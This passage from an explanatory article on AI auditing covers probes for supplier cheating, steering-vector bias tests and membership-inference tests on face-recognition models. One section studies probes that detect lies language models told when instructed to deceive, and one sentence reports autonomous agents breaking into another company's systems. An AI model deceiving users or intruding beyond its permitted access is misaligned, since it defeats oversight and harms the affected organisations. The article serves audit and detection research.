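In the second task, the supplier cheats by sometimes returning the model's response to a different person from the one it was asked about. The researchers chose a substitute who resembled the first person as closely as possible, except that the model gave the opposite answer with similar confidence.

When the auditor saw only yes-or-no answers, AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. Either answer is plausible for any person, and an auditor who doesn't already know the model has nothing to check the answer against. On average, seeing the score behind the answer added 0.08 to AUROC, and the internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it keeps details about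 the person that later layers discard.

The overall figure of about 0.69 is an average over all the query budgets and probe sizes, so larger probes with more queries did better. The figure also depends on how carefully the supplier cheats. In a simpler version, the researchers chose the most similar person with the opposite answer, without matching the confidence. The substitutes then tended to have scores near zero, and detection from the score alone was almost perfect.

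Probing internal values this way probably would not expose a supplier who keeps a separate, fairer model for its auditors. The probe detects a mismatch between the query and the calculation, and a second model that processed the query would produce no mismatch. The experiment provides evidence only about swapped inputs, and applying even that evidence to face recognition is extrapolation. Face recognition auditors do have more to work with if the system returns scores or embeddings rather than only a yes or no.

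### Lies, and faults the auditor didn't train for

The third task used recorded replies from Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Some replies were lies that the models told because they had been instructed to deceive. Probes given 3,000 replies but no internal layers reached an AUROC of 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 of probes given only 100 replies and one internal layer. With both 3,000 replies and an internal layer, AUROC rose to 0.98. Deeper layers added little, except in Mistral.

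The probes did much worse on other kinds of lie, such as denying knowledge of an answer to a user who had stated a harmful purpose. With the most data and access, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind of lie the probes did no better than guessing. More training data often made them worse on these other lies, perhaps because they learned details specific to the first kind. These figures don't apply to face extractors, which don't converse, but a buyer who trains a backdoor detector on one kind of trigger has reason to worry that it will also do worse on others.

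Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and suppliers could bargain, since more queries can make up for less access in some audits. Their results support this for fairness gaps but hardly at all for substituted answers, where no number of queries replaced the missing scores. Their charts also show the best of 64 runs for each combination, but a real auditor wouldn't know which run was best and usually wouldn't have over a thousand similar models with known faults to train a probe on.

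Suppliers can also restrict an audit in ways the experiment didn't vary. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous agents broke into Hugging Face. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven agreed questions, and they couldn't query the main model involved.

### Bias that ordinary prompts missed

Access to a model's internals looks more valuable when the auditor can change them as well as read them. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) compared two ways of testing whether language models' simulated decisions about loans, criminal trials, university admissions and medical diagnoses depend on gender or race.

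The ordinary way is to change the prompt, for example from "male" to "female", and see whether the answer changes. For the white-box test, the researchers first found a direction in the model's internal values that ran from masculine to feminine. They removed explicit mentions of gender from the prompt, moved the internal values to a neutral point, and then pushed them by varying amounts in each direction. If h is the model's internal representation of an applicant after the move to neutral, and v is the gender direction, the model continues its calculation from

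h′ = h + λv

where λ runs from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine). The bias score is the slope of the model's answer as λ increases.

The table shows the results for credit decisions, in percentage points. A negative score means the model rated women as bad risks less often than men. In the last column, the researchers returned to ordinary prompts but gave the applicants first names that belong almost entirely to one sex.

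| Model | Gender stated in prompt | Internal values changed | Strongly gendered names in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.7 | −5.1 | −4.3 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.2 | −2.4 | −2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.3 | −1.2 | −0.9 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | +1.1 | −3.7 | −1.8 |

The standard prompts barely detected the bias in Llama and gave the wrong direction for Fin-Llama3, a version trained for finance. Testing with names then confirmed the direction that the white-box test had found. The sizes of the bias are harder to compare because one method measures a difference between groups and the other measures a slope. The test also needed names used almost entirely by one sex. Including names for which up to about 10% of bearers were of the other sex shrank Llama's score from −4.3 to −1.3.

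This result partly supports both sides of the dispute. The white-box test found a bias that the standard prompts had missed, but a better black-box test found it too. An experienced auditor might have tried names anyway, and the researchers' admissions task used them from the start.

The results on race are less certain. Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, convicted speakers of African American Language 2.9 points more often than speakers of White Mainstream English when only the dialect in the prompt differed. Changing its internal values gave a score of 19.7. But a race direction derived from a different set of texts gave 4.6, and stating the defendant's race gave −14.7, the opposite bias. Cyberey and colleagues think the two white-box scores differ because they come from different layers. They confirmed their method with an independent test only for gender in the credit task.

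The researchers did not test the method on a face extractor. An auditor with access to the extractor's internal values could look for a direction that corresponds to skin tone and check whether moving along it changes the similarity scores. This might separate the effect of skin tone from the effect of poor lighting, which are often mixed together in photographs of real people.

### Was this person in the training data?

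Ana may want to know whether a supplier trained its extractor on her photographs, for instance so that she can use her right under European law to have personal data erased. Auditors also have a reason to ask, because testing a model on people who appear in its training data can make it look more accurate than it is.

Öztürk and Marcel looked for the answer in embeddings. Training pulls photographs of the same person together, but only for people in the training data, so those people's embeddings may end up more tightly grouped than a stranger's. The simplest measure of this is the average cosine between all pairs of a person's k photographs:

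s̄ = (sum of cos(e_i, e_j) over all pairs) / (k(k − 1)/2)

If three photographs of Ana have cosines of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 with one another, their average, s̄, is 0.7. The auditor checks whether 0.7 is unusually high for that extractor. A second measure uses the length R of the average embedding, and also needs only the embeddings. The other two are modelled on quantities the training software calculated, so the auditor has to know the scale s and margin m from training.

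If everyone has the same number of photographs, k, the second measure, R, ranks people exactly as s̄ does and gives the auditor no extra information, because R² = (1 + (k − 1)s̄)/k for embeddings of length 1. If the numbers differ, people with fewer photographs tend to get higher values of R whether or not they were in the training data. An auditor should therefore use the same number of photographs for everyone, which Öztürk and Marcel didn't do.

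The researchers trained 180 models, one for each combination of three network sizes, three training losses, four training durations and five numbers of people in the training data. For the models trained longest, the table shows the AUROC for distinguishing people in the training data from other people in the same photo collection. Each range covers the nine combinations of network size and loss.

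| People in the training data | Best single measure | All four measures combined |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99 to 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| 50,000 | 0.79 to 0.86 | 0.85 to 0.92 |
| 100,000 | 0.64 to 0.73 | 0.68 to 0.80 |

The number of people in the training data had the largest effect. A network trained to separate 100,000 people presumably learns features that work on almost any face, so it groups a stranger's photographs nearly as tightly as those of someone in the training data. Longer training made strangers easier to tell apart from people in the training data. Increasing the passes through the data from 5 to 40 raised the AUROC of s̄ by 0.38 with 10,000 people and by 0.16 with 100,000. Network size and training loss mattered far less across the whole study, though with 100,000 people the two groups were easier to tell apart in the largest networks than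 in the smallest.

An auditor who chooses the wrong people for comparison can easily get a misleadingly high score. Photographs that are taken from the side or are of poor quality produce loosely grouped embeddings whether or not the person was in the training data. Öztürk and Marcel estimate that including side views in the comparison photographs would raise an AUROC of 0.71 by 0.26, to 0.97, and that poor image quality would raise it by 0.22. Both increases are larger than the 0.21 that training adds above guessing (0.5). The same effect could mislead Ana, because if all her photographs are sharp portraits, their embeddings will be tightly grouped even if she was not in the training data.

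Even the best result for 100,000 people, an AUROC of 0.80, is weak evidence about any one person. If the scores of people in the training data and of outsiders follow bell curves of equal width, a test that wrongly flags 1% of outsiders would detect only about 13% of the people in the data. Suppose 10,000 people ask whether they were in the data, and 100 of them were. The test would correctly flag about 13 of those 100 and wrongly flag 99 others.

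### Testing for a whole collection

An auditor who asks about a whole collection of photographs can average over many people. Under the same assumptions, an AUROC of 0.73 means the average scores of the two groups differ by about 0.87 standard deviations. With 100 people from the suspected collection and 100 comparable outsiders, that difference would be about six standard errors. Averaging could help uncover contaminated tests like those Dai and colleagues studied, but the auditor would need outsiders whose photographs came from the same kind of source.

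Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Have I Seen You?*, ran a related test on models trained with artificial faces, which developers use partly to protect the privacy of real people. For all 11 face models, they identified which of 11 artificial collections the developer had used. They then tried to identify the collection of real faces used to build the generator of the artificial ones, and succeeded in 54.5% of cases, compared with about 14% for a random guess among the seven candidates. The test relies on a list of candidates, which wouldn't include a supplier's private collection.

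### Would the weights help?

Several earlier tests of whether particular data was used to train a face model relied on the model's internal values. DeAlcala and colleagues' Membership Inference Test trains a classifier on these values, and Öztürk and Marcel report that it reached up to 90% accuracy on three large face networks. The method in *Inference Attacks Against Face Recognition Model without Classification Layers* (2024) compares internal values with averages that the network stored during training, and was tested on two models.

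These figures don't show how much the extra access helps. The white-box tests check whether the supplier used a particular photograph, while the 180-model study tested whether it used any photograph of a particular person. The models and comparison photographs also differ, and 90% accuracy isn't on the same scale as an AUROC of 0.80. The best white-box test can't be worse than the best test on embeddings, but it isn't known how much better it would be on a face model trained on many people. Öztürk and Marcel cite Rezaei and Liu, who found in other models that even an auditor with internal access may do only modestly better than guessing if the model works well on new data.

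The 180-model study is more relevant to commercial extractors than the experiments on small classifiers or language models, because it used standard face networks and losses. However, all of its models were trained on one public collection, and its largest clean comparison had 100,000 people in training, about a twentieth of the number in WebFace42M. If the trend continues, these four measures will reveal very little about any one person when an extractor is trained on millions, though a method that used the full embeddings might reveal more.

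Auditors may not need access to embeddings. The average cosine depends only on pairwise similarities, so an auditor could approximate it from a service that returns similarity scores, as long as the service doesn't round or rescale them too heavily. According to Öztürk and Marcel, an earlier system called FACE-AUDITOR used similarity scores, with a reported accuracy of up to 99% on four models designed to learn new people from a few photographs. A result that strong is unlikely for a large commercial extractor. Ana would learn more from a search of the supplier's training records, which doesn't require the weights or embeddings, but the supplier would have to have kept the records and allow the search.
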